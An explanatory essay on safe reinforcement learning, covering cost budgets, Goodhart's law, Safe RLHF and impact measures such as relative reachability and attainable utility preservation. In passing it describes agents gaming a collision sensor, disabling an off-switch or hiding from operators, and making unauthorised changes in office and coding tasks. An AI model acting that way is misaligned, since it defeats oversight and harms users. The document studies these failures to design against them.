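# Whether measurable proxies can capture safety requirements in long-horizon AI objective functions

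## Objectives, costs and the gap between a safety measure and safety

An objective function is the quantity that developers train or program an AI system to maximise. It might be a chess program's chance of winning or the number of parcels a delivery robot drops off in a day. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this approach the standard model of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine finds behaviour that achieves it. Similarly, control engineers minimise cost functions and economists maximise welfare.

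Many proposals for safe AI stay within that model by expressing safety as something a computer can calculate at each moment and add up over time, such as a count of accidents that must stay under a limit, or a deduction from the system's score for each option it destroys. A *safety requirement* is whatever people want to be true of a system's behaviour and its effects, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the requirement. The dispute is over how far anyone can rely on the proxy once a capable system works to improve its score over a long period.

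### Agents, rewards and returns

Most of the proposals use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, the *agent*, learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and selects an *action*. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action or a probability for each available action. A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states and actions.

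Reward arrives step by step, but designers want the agent to do well over the whole run. The *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually with each later reward scaled down by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Because chance affects what happens, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over possible runs. Only the immediate reward counts when γ = 0, while all rewards count equally when γ = 1. With γ = 1, the sum can grow without limit over an unending run, and two policies with infinite returns cannot be ranked. Any γ below 1 keeps the total finite if the rewards are bounded. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that a constant reward R on every step sums to R/(1−γ), so a reward of 1 with γ = 0.9 gives a return of 10.

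The same expression gives the agent's *effective horizon*. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), the same total as if the agent counted that many steps in full and ignored the rest. With γ = 0.99, a standard setting, the horizon is about 100 steps. This is a rule of thumb, since rewards beyond step 100 still count. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its undiscounted value, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* therefore distinguishes 1/(1−γ), which it calls the quasi-horizon, from the number of steps that carry half of the total weight, which is about 69 at γ = 0.99.

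*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) studied agents that adjust a search algorithm's settings while it runs. Agents that were competitive on small problems failed dramatically on large ones. The paper conjectures that the longer runs extended past the horizon, so training almost ignored the later rewards.

A step also has no fixed length in seconds. With γ = 0.99, an agent that decides once a second has a horizon of about 100 seconds, while one that decides ten times a second has a horizon of about ten seconds. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026), which studies control of a type of rocket engine, sets γ so that the horizon spans the same physical time however often the controller acts. With one-second steps, a horizon as long as an eight-hour working shift is 28,800 steps and needs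 a γ of about 0.999965. The choice of γ therefore partly determines which harms are near enough to count in the objective.

### Costs, budgets and penalties

A designer can put safety into the reward by subtracting a *penalty* whenever something unwanted happens. Alternatively, the designer can record unsafe behaviour at each step as a separate number, called a *cost*, and set an upper limit on the total, called a *cost budget*. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write total cost in the same form as the return, Σ γᵗcₜ, and require its expected value to stay at or below a limit d. With a budget, the designer sets how much unsafe behaviour is allowed rather than how much reward to subtract for it, and uses constrained optimisation to find a policy with a high return within that limit.

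Designers have reasons to express safety as a number. OpenAI argued for doing so when it released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments in which robots cross cluttered spaces. An agent that learns by trial and error will try dangerous things along the way. OpenAI's first step towards preventing this was to quantify it, by working out what people can measure and how changes in the measure relate to the outcome they want. A training algorithm can then reduce the number just as it increases reward, and a tester can compare a finished system against a threshold.

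Ray, Achiam and Amodei also wanted to make methods easier to compare. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, they pointed out that research groups used different environments and evaluation procedures, which made it hard to tell which methods were most promising. They provided 18 shared environments and asked researchers to report how well the final policy does its task, how well it keeps within its cost limits, and the agent's average cost over all of training. OpenAI expected that people would eventually measure the safety of AI systems much as they measure accuracy, and that governments might base standards on the results.

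Ray and colleagues describe safety work as reducing or avoiding harm, and add that in practice this means avoiding hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. Hazards serve as a proxy for harm because they are much easier to define and detect. In Safety Gym the hazard is clutter, and the robot incurs a cost for running into it. Whether a low cost means little harm depends on how good the list of hazards is.

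Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in the cost function can itself produce an unsafe agent, so separate costs may only move the problem of specifying what people want. They reply that researchers can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with rewards, and that a rule such as not striking a human stays relevant whatever the agent is building. This would save people from writing every rule afresh for each task, but it does not establish that a learned rule covers the whole safety requirement.

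### A robot among warehouse workers

Suppose a wheeled robot carries shelves around a warehouse where people also work. Its state includes its position, speed, load and sensor readings of the people nearby. Its actions are motor commands, and it earns a reward for each shelf it delivers. Each contact its bumper registers adds 1 to the cost. Managers track collisions per shift and set a budget of one per hundred shifts on average. The safety requirement is that nobody gets hurt and that workers can always stop the robot.

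Collisions per shift is a sensible measure because collisions injure people, a bumper that detects them is cheap, and managers can use the figure to compare two robots or two versions of the same software. It can still fail to reflect the safety requirement in three ways, and fixing one may not help with the others.

The requirement may not fit the mathematical form. The budget limits an average, so 999 clean shifts followed by one shift with ten collisions satisfy it exactly, although the requirement does not allow such averaging. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish a limit on expected total cost from a constraint that must hold at every time step. One of their examples is the minimum distance a self-driving car must always keep from obstacles. They note that per-step constraints are significantly harder to handle, and that engineers often enforce them with a separate mechanism outside the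 learned policy.

The other half of the requirement, "workers can always stop it", fits even worse. It is a *modal requirement*, which means it concerns what people could do, whether or not they ever do it. Suppose nobody has reason to press the stop button during two shifts, but in one of them a loose cable has disabled it. The robot drives the same routes and the count is zero in both shifts, yet only the shift with the working button met the requirement. A more sensitive bumper would not detect the fault. The designer would have to find some other quantity to sum, and it is disputed whether a suitable one always exists.

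A measure may also miss some harms. A count of collisions leaves out a worker who falls while jumping out of the robot's path, and one who strains a shoulder because the robot now brings shelves faster than anyone can comfortably unload them. It also gives a brushed sleeve the same weight as a crushed foot.

Whether warehouse robots appear to improve safety can depend on which injuries are counted. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) describes research in which Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres had 40% fewer severe injuries than its traditional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries, with an especially large increase during busy periods such as Prime Day. According to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, the non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and other results of repetitive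 work. A safety measure that counted only collisions would miss them.

Other injury figures support different conclusions. Amazon reports from its own data that recordable incidents and incidents causing lost working time were both less frequent at its robotic sites than at its other sites in 2022. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a report that put serious injuries at robotic sites in 2019 at 7.9 per 100 workers, more than 54% above the rate at Amazon's other sites. These figures cover different years and count different things, so all of them could be right. A manager who tracked only one of them could conclude that the robots make work safer or more dangerous, depending on which one it was.

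Finally, the agent may alter the measurement. The usual formalism places the calculation of reward and cost outside the agent, where the agent cannot change it at will. In the warehouse, however, the bumper is attached to the robot. The robot might learn to press against people too gently to trigger the bumper, or to turn so that they touch a side without a sensor. It could learn this without any concept of deceit, because training reinforces whatever behaviour goes with a lower count. Testing the bumper before training would not reveal the problem, because the count becomes inaccurate through what the robot learns to do. The strained shoulder is a different problem, because the count never included it.

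### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered a version of this problem before AI researchers did. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who was an adviser at the Bank of England for many years. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the first reference to the law is in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", which Goodhart presented at a conference in Sydney in July 1975.

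Goodhart's own account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), starts with the control of inflation. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, which they could hope to manage, in order to keep prices stable. The money supply could be defined in several ways, and each country tended to choose the definition that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust explained some of this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the quantities that governments had chosen as targets. Goodhart concluded that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

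The original correlation may have had a real cause. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines policy-makers who notice that sales of wedding rings predict births a year or so later. The link is real, since couples buy rings, marry and have children. If the government restricts ring sales to slow population growth, people will marry without rings or have children without marrying. The link will then disappear, because it depended on customs that held only while nobody was using ring sales to control births.

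In the warehouse, collisions per shift might predict injuries very well across a hundred robots that nobody had trained to reduce collisions. But training applies *optimisation pressure*, meaning how intensively a system searches for behaviour that scores well, and may produce behaviour that lowers the count without reducing injuries. Goodhart also noticed that the authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may not intervene when they see someone manipulating the figures. A firm that advertises its robots' collision rate has a similar reason not to examine closely how the robots achieve it.

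Goodhart's law is limited as evidence about AI. Goodhart meant it as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. It describes a tendency but doesn't show which measures might remain reliable under pressure, or how much pressure a particular measure can withstand, and researchers disagree on these points.

### The main positions

Advocates of constrained reinforcement learning, including Ray and colleagues, hold that the natural way to state safety requirements is as separate costs with explicit limits. Others would penalise an agent for its side effects, so that it largely preserves the options open to people and other agents. A more ambitious proposal is to have the agent maximise people's long-term power to pursue their own goals. Russell thinks people are very unlikely to be able to specify objectives completely and correctly for capable machines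 in the real world, and would build machines that remain uncertain about the true objective. Others accept that every available measure is imperfect, and would keep using measures but limit how hard the system optimises them.

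## Keeping costs under a budget

The main practical argument for recording unsafe behaviour as a separate cost and limiting the total is that a limit is easier to choose than a penalty. A warehouse manager can probably say how many collisions per hundred shifts are tolerable. It is much harder to say how many deliveries one collision is worth, which a designer has to decide when subtracting a penalty from the reward. OpenAI illustrated this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be the most profitable policy. With a budget, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

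Ray and colleagues point out that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour. If it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing useful. A robot might avoid collisions by never moving, for example. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), Paternain, Chamon and colleagues add that tuning the weights on several requirements can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because a weight has no straightforward relation to how well the final policy meets its requirement. Even a penalty that produces a safe final policy does nothing to keep costs within limits during training.

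Budgets also fit how people usually think about safety. Ray and colleagues argue that a safety measure generally has a saturation point, below which further reductions no longer make the system meaningfully safer. The budget represents that point. Under a fixed penalty, the robot stays willing to give up the same number of deliveries to avoid a collision, however rare collisions have become, whereas a budget lets it concentrate on deliveries once it is within the limit.

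### The constrained Markov decision process

The states, actions, rewards and discount factor described earlier, together with the probability of each next state given the current state and action, make up a *Markov decision process*. A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each. With a single cost, the agent's problem is:

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

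Here π is the policy, E is the average over possible runs, and d is the budget. Eitan Altman did the foundational work on CMDPs in the 1990s. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998), he analysed total expected cost, of which discounted cost is a special case, and he published a book on CMDPs in 1999.

The limit takes priority over the reward, so no number of extra deliveries can make up for exceeding the budget, and policies that stay within it are ranked by reward alone. Altman also showed that when the numbers of states and actions are finite, some optimal policy uses the same rule at every time step, although that rule may have to choose between actions at random. For example, a robot with one fast route and one safe route may do best by choosing between them at random, in the proportion that uses up the budget exactly.

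Kushwaha and colleagues describe an exact solution by linear programming for problems of moderate size in which the designer knows all the probabilities. The unknowns are the discounted frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each state. The expected return and the expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so a standard solver can find the best policy. Only these average frequencies count toward the budget, so clean shifts can offset a terrible one, as in the earlier warehouse example.

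### How the multiplier enforces the budget

Most robots have far too many possible states for a linear program, and their designers do not know the probabilities. The usual alternative is the Lagrangian method, which combines the return and the budget into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The *multiplier* λ is never negative and works as a fine per unit of cost. While λ stays fixed, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. The algorithm trains the policy on this reward for a while, measures the policy's cost, and then updates the multiplier:

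λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d))

The step size α sets how fast the fine changes. The fine goes up when the policy exceeds the budget, because the bracket is then positive, and comes down when the policy is under budget, though never below zero. The algorithm then resumes training with the new fine.

Suppose the warehouse robot can drive only fast or slowly. Per hundred shifts, it delivers 40,000 shelves with three collisions if it drives fast, and 34,000 with none if it drives slowly. The budget is one collision per hundred shifts, the fine starts at zero and α is 300. For simplicity, every block of a hundred shifts matches these averages.

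With no fine, the robot drives fast and exceeds the budget by two collisions, so the fine rises by 600 shelves per collision after each block, to 600, 1,200, 1,800 and then 2,400. Once the fine is above 2,000, the total fine for three collisions outweighs the 6,000 extra deliveries from driving fast, so the robot slows down. It is now one collision under budget, so the fine falls by 300 per block, to 2,100 and then 1,800, and the robot speeds up again. From then on, it drives fast in one block out of three and averages one collision and 36,000 deliveries per hundred shifts, the best possible result within the budget.

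No fixed fine guarantees that result. The robot always drives fast if the fine is below 2,000 and slowly if it is above, and at exactly 2,000 both score the same. Paternain and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, some finite fine gives the penalised problem the same optimal value as the budgeted one, but knowing that fine may not be enough to find the policy.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a patrolling agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another place. The best policy chooses with equal probability between the two moves available at each location, and no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that an agent learns it. A designer who stops the Lagrangian method and keeps the latest policy can therefore end up with a bad one.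 To fix this, they make the multiplier part of the state the agent observes and keep updating it after deployment, much as the warehouse robot's fine kept changing. They prove that the long-run averages then meet every limit with probability one and that the reward comes close to the optimum, provided that some policy can meet all the limits with room to spare.

Ray and colleagues tested the Lagrangian method in Safety Gym, with a budget of 25 unsafe interactions per episode of 1,000 steps. They added the multiplier to two standard training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and compared the results with ordinary PPO, which receives no information about unsafe interactions. Averaged over the 18 environments, the Lagrangian versions reduced the amount by which agents exceeded the budget by 97% and 98%, but earned only 24% and 33% of ordinary PPO's return. With the four-legged robot, the hardest to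 control, these returns fell to 0% and 5%. A rival method, Constrained Policy Optimization, which calculates a new penalty at every update, kept 78% of the return but left 59% of the excess. The researchers tuned the algorithms by hand and used three runs per environment, so the exact figures matter less than the overall pattern, which is that the Lagrangian method enforced the budget on average but greatly reduced returns.

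The Lagrangian agents still behaved unsafely during training, incurring costs at about a quarter of ordinary PPO's rate. Ray and colleagues note that standard methods that store no past experience and build no model of the world must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this with an algorithm that learns how the robot's actions affect its surroundings. It samples many versions of those dynamics that fit the data so far and requires the policy to stay within a stricter budget in all of them. They prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the original budget in every training episode. The proof assumes a known limit on the initial model's error and at least one policy that is safe under every version within that limit, so someone has to know a fair amount about the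 robot before it starts to learn. Because the guarantee covers expected cost, an individual episode can still exceed the budget.

### Averages, tails and zero tolerance

An expected-cost budget is only one way to limit cost. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven common forms of constraint. These differ in whether they limit an average or a probability, and in whether they apply to a whole run or to every step, so a policy can count as safe under one form and unsafe under another.

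A robot following policy A causes a cost of 1 in every shift, while a robot following policy B causes no cost in 99% of shifts and a cost of 100 in the other 1%. Both policies have an expected cost of 1 per shift. The limits in the table are examples.

| Limit on the cost of a shift | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of at most 1 | Meets it (1) | Meets it (1) |
| At most a 0.5% chance of a cost of 10 or more | Meets it (0%) | Breaks it (1%) |
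| Average of at most 10 over the worst 5% of shifts | Meets it (1) | Breaks it (20) |
| No cost at all, ever | Breaks it | Breaks it |

The limit in the second row is a *chance constraint*, which caps the probability that total cost reaches some level. The result depends heavily on that level. If the manager instead allowed a 1% chance of any cost, policy B would pass and policy A would fail in every shift. A chance constraint also doesn't measure how far a bad shift goes past the level, so policy B's rare cost could rise from 100 to 10,000 without changing the probability in the table.

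The third row uses *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes. For policy B, the worst 5% of shifts average 20, because 1% cost 100 and the other 4% cost nothing. Unlike the chance constraint, CVaR grows with the size of the rare cost. When the fraction covers all shifts, CVaR becomes the ordinary expected cost and the two policies are equal again. The designer has to choose the fraction as well as the limit. A disaster that happens once in a million shifts makes little difference to the average over the worst 5% unless its cost is enormous.

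Which policy is safer depends on what the numbers stand for. If each unit is a scuffed box, a hundred scuffed boxes at once are probably no worse than one in each of a hundred shifts. But if a cost of 1 is a bruise and a cost of 100 is a death, few people would consider the policies equally safe. The designer could give death a cost of 100,000, but would then be deciding how many bruises are as bad as a death, which is the kind of judgement a budget was meant to avoid.

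An expected-cost budget does restrict rare disasters to some extent. If costs cannot be negative and average at most 1, then at most 1% of shifts can cost 100 or more. Policy B is exactly at that bound. Wachi and colleagues give a similar result for unsafe states: the probability of entering one is at most the expected number of visits. A designer can therefore keep the chance of failure in a run at or below one in a thousand by limiting expected visits, without discounting, to 0.001. This bound is conservative because ten visits in one run count as ten, although only one run has failed.

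Expected cost is popular largely because it is convenient. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, they combine into one sum that any ordinary learning algorithm can maximise, which is why the Lagrangian method is so simple. According to Wachi and colleagues, the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in a run is quite hard to constrain directly, and most research relies on approximations or extra assumptions. So the popularity of expected cost is weak evidence that people's safety requirements are about averages.

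### When any cost is a catastrophe

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a positive budget is wrong in principle when a cost represents a catastrophe. A positive budget makes sense for battery use or wear and tear, where some cost is acceptable. But for a robot that might strike a person, they say there is "no meaningful notion of an 'acceptable' amount of catastrophic failure". They see a positive budget as a training setting that has become part of the problem definition. Their claim amounts to setting Ray and colleagues' saturation point at zero for catastrophes.

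They would require the probability of ever incurring a cost to be zero. Mathematically, this removes the differences in the table, because when costs cannot be negative, their expected total is zero only if the probability of any cost is zero. Discounting does not change this as long as γ is above zero. Researchers can therefore write the requirement as an ordinary CMDP with d = 0.

The Lagrangian method works poorly in this setting. With d = 0, the update becomes λ ← λ + αJ_c(π), and since cost is never negative, the fine can never go down. If it starts low, the agent may behave unsafely for a long time. If it gets too high, the agent may become permanently overcautious. In the warehouse example, the fine would settle above 2,000 and the robot would always drive slowly, which is correct there. In a harder task, the fine can become so large that the robot stops doing the work.

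SB-TRPO limits how much each update can change the policy. It estimates the largest cost reduction possible within that limit, requires a set fraction of that reduction (75% in the main experiments), and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version reaches the lowest cost any policy can achieve, including zero where possible. If the fraction is below 100%, it also reaches the highest reward available at that cost.

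Wagner and colleagues tested a practical version on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and counted the episodes that ended without any cost. On three easier tasks, 98% to 100% of episodes did, but on the four harder ones only 66% to 79% did. CPO was safe more often on three of those four, but its average reward there was negative. When they gave the older methods a cost budget of 15, these methods became much less safe on the easier tasks without gaining much more reward. On harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety clearly declined.

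The experiments support the view that agents given a loose budget tend to use it. They also show that learned policies can remain far from zero cost. On one task, about a third of episodes included at least one violation. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment and assume that training takes place in a simulator or another setting where accidents do no harm.

Designers who cannot reduce the risk of catastrophe to zero still have to decide how much risk to accept. Kushwaha and colleagues cite work on spacecraft landings that limits the probability of a crash to a small positive value. Engineers can set such a limit without thinking that any crash is acceptable. All the designs they can choose from carry some risk, so a requirement of exactly zero would reject every one without showing which is least dangerous. Wagner and colleagues' argument is therefore more convincing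 about what a catastrophe budget should aim for than about whether designers can do without a positive number.

### Budgets for language models

Language model developers have adopted the same form. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which response people prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict when a user asks for help with something dangerous.

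Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates the two. People judge which response is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. One set of judgements trains a reward model r, and the other trains a *cost model* C. For a prompt x and a response y, the objective is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0

A further limit keeps the trained model's responses statistically close to those of the original model. Although this resembles a CMDP, it normally has only one step because the whole response counts as a single action. The budget does not accumulate over a long conversation or a week of work by an agent.

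Safe RLHF aims for an average modelled cost of zero or less but does not formally guarantee it. Averaging is also more permissive here than in the warehouse, because negative modelled costs can offset positive ones. For example, ninety-nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 99 average zero.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical guarantee. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets aside part of the data for a safety test. It trains a candidate model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, in which a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs is added to their average. The method then has the candidate answer the reserved prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on its average cost:

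upper bound = average cost + t × s/√m

Here m is the number of test responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution at the chosen confidence level. If the bound is at or below the threshold, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers might go back to the original model.

By the theorem, the probability of returning a model whose average modelled cost exceeds the threshold is at most δ, a number the developers choose. With δ = 0.1, no more than about one run of the whole procedure in ten should return such a model. This does not guarantee that 90% of responses will be safe, since a model that passes may still give some very harmful ones. The proof depends on independent test prompts, an average that follows a normal distribution, and users who send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu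 and colleagues note that people may reword their requests to avoid detection, which would violate the last assumption.

In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, the procedure never returned a model that exceeded the threshold. If the true failure rate were 10% and the trials were independent, this would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result fits the theorem. In another experiment, with one run of each method at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. These tests used the cost model itself to decide what was safe. GPT-4 separately compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and rated HC-RLHF's less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29. This is some evidence of a real improvement, though the sample is small and the judge is also automated.

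HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, which determine the differences between costs but not their zero point. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the same comparisons equally well but could make a model that had passed the test fail it. HC-RLHF leaves out the extra terms in Safe RLHF's training that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless responses down.

Both methods require developers to retrain the language model, perhaps again whenever the safety requirement changes. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply the budget while a finished model is producing its answers. Their method, LARA, uses a small set of prompts to find one multiplier, λ, and then scores responses by r − λC. The average modelled cost never rises as λ increases, so LARA can find the right value by repeatedly halving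 the range that contains it. In the simplest application, the language model writes several complete answers and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This version performed best among the inference-time methods they tested and came close to methods that retrain the model.

For complete answers, the ideal multiplier solves the expected-cost problem, and the researchers bound the error from estimating it on a small sample. Picking the best of a few answers only approximates the ideal distribution over answers. Some systems instead use the score to steer each word or word fragment. An exact solution would then require averaging over every possible continuation, and the researchers describe LARA as a heuristic in this setting, with no guarantee that the budget holds. Neither version limits the cost of an individual answer. RAD, a 2026 training method with the same lead author, constrains the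 whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF and LARA all apply the budget to the cost model's output. If that model assigns a low cost to working instructions for making a poison, an answer containing them helps meet the budget. A larger safety test would estimate the average modelled cost more precisely, but it would not correct this mistake.

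## Penalising lost options and losses to other agents

Costs and budgets restrict only the harms somebody has thought to define. A warehouse manager could set costs for collisions and damaged stock but not think of a robot leaving a crate where nobody can get it out. Some researchers propose that the objective protect future possibilities instead. Wedging a crate, breaking a machine and deleting a file all remove things somebody could have done later, so one penalty for lost possibilities might cover all three, along with harms nobody foresaw. An *impact measure* is a penalty of this kind, based on how much an agent's actions change what it or others can still reach or achieve.

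Listing every unwanted change is laborious even for office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model made a change the user had not authorised, such as forwarding one of two similar emails without asking which one the user meant. Such changes also occurred in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. To detect them, the researchers had to list the changes each task permitted. The coding agents in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) completed more than 95% of their tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing unintended harm.

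### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract an impact penalty from the ordinary reward at every step:

total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the agent's current state, s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is the weight of the penalty. They prefer a penalty to a fixed constraint because some tasks require irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. A robot can usually avoid breaking a vase by taking a few extra seconds to walk round it. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the time saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for making the omelette.

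The measure d depends on how easily the agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γᵣ is a discount factor, and the maximum is over all policies. It is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if the agent can never get there. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set S:

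d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Taking the maximum with zero for each state separately means that a gain in one place cannot cancel a loss in another.

Suppose a crate blocks a doorway in the warehouse. It can stand in any of four places in a row: a corner, the doorway, a bay and an aisle. The robot can push it one place at a time in either direction, but cannot get behind it once it is in the corner. If only pushes count as steps and γᵣ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

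| Where the crate might need to go | From the doorway | From the bay | From the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Doorway | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bay | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Aisle | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the baseline, the crate is in the doorway. Pushing it into the bay loses 0.09 for the corner and 0.1 for the doorway, an average loss of 0.0475 over the four places. Pushing it into the corner loses 1, 0.9 and 0.81 for the other three places, an average loss of 0.6775 over all four.

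Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for clearing the doorway by pushing the crate into the corner, but only 0.9 for using the bay, because it has to drive round the crate first. Without a penalty, it chooses the corner. If the penalty applies once, when the robot moves the crate, the bay becomes the better choice when β exceeds about 0.16. If β exceeds about 19, even the bay's small penalty outweighs the reward, and the robot leaves the crate in the doorway. The range of acceptable weights is wide in this example, but the designer still has to find it. With γᵣ = 1, only irreversible losses count, so the penalties become 0 for the bay and 0.75 for the corner.

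Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so the penalty was the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues compared this penalty with relative reachability in a *gridworld*, a small simulated world made of squares. The agent had to push a box out of its way, and whichever way it pushed, it could not restore the exact starting position. Under the older penalty, the agent took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner for good. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

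### Choosing what to compare with

The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Using the starting state, an obvious choice, can penalise the agent for changes it did not cause. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer who eats it. Once the sushi is gone, no state that contains it is reachable. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability penalised the agent for this loss, so the agent learned to take the dish off the belt, a behaviour called *interference*.

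An *inaction baseline* compares the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But this baseline can lead to *offsetting*. In a third gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent kept incurring penalties for as long as the vase stayed intact. With discounted reachability, the agent learned to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

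### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, dealt with offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing at that same step. With this *stepwise inaction* baseline, the agent pays for each change once, when it makes it. They also replaced reachability with *attainable utility*, which is how well the agent could still do at some other goal. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each representing one such goal. For the i-th of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best expected return the agent could get after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses:

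penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

AUP reward = r − λ × penalty / scale

Because the penalty is divided by the scale, multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten does not change it. In the crate example, suppose there is one auxiliary goal for each place the crate could go, so that the table gives the attainable utilities. These total 3.61 if the agent does nothing. Moving the crate to the bay changes the four values by a total of 0.38, or about 11% of 3.61, and moving it to the corner changes them by 2.81, or about 78%.

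The bay's figure is twice what it would be if only losses counted, because AUP also penalises gains. People rarely mind an agent becoming more able to do what they want, but Turner and colleagues penalise gains so that people remain able to correct the agent. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides from its operators or disables its off-switch becomes more able to pursue almost every goal than if it had done nothing. Penalising any change discourages such actions, which a penalty for losses alone would not do.

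Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds with episodes of at most 20 steps. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without jamming a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase without putting it back. The auxiliary rewards were random numbers with no information about these side effects. The full method, which planned ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld, achieved the best outcome in all five. A version that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch, and a version with the inaction baseline put the vase back. In one gridworld, as few as five random reward functions were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others, so preserving its ability to achieve arbitrary goals also preserves its ability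 to achieve the one the designer failed to specify.

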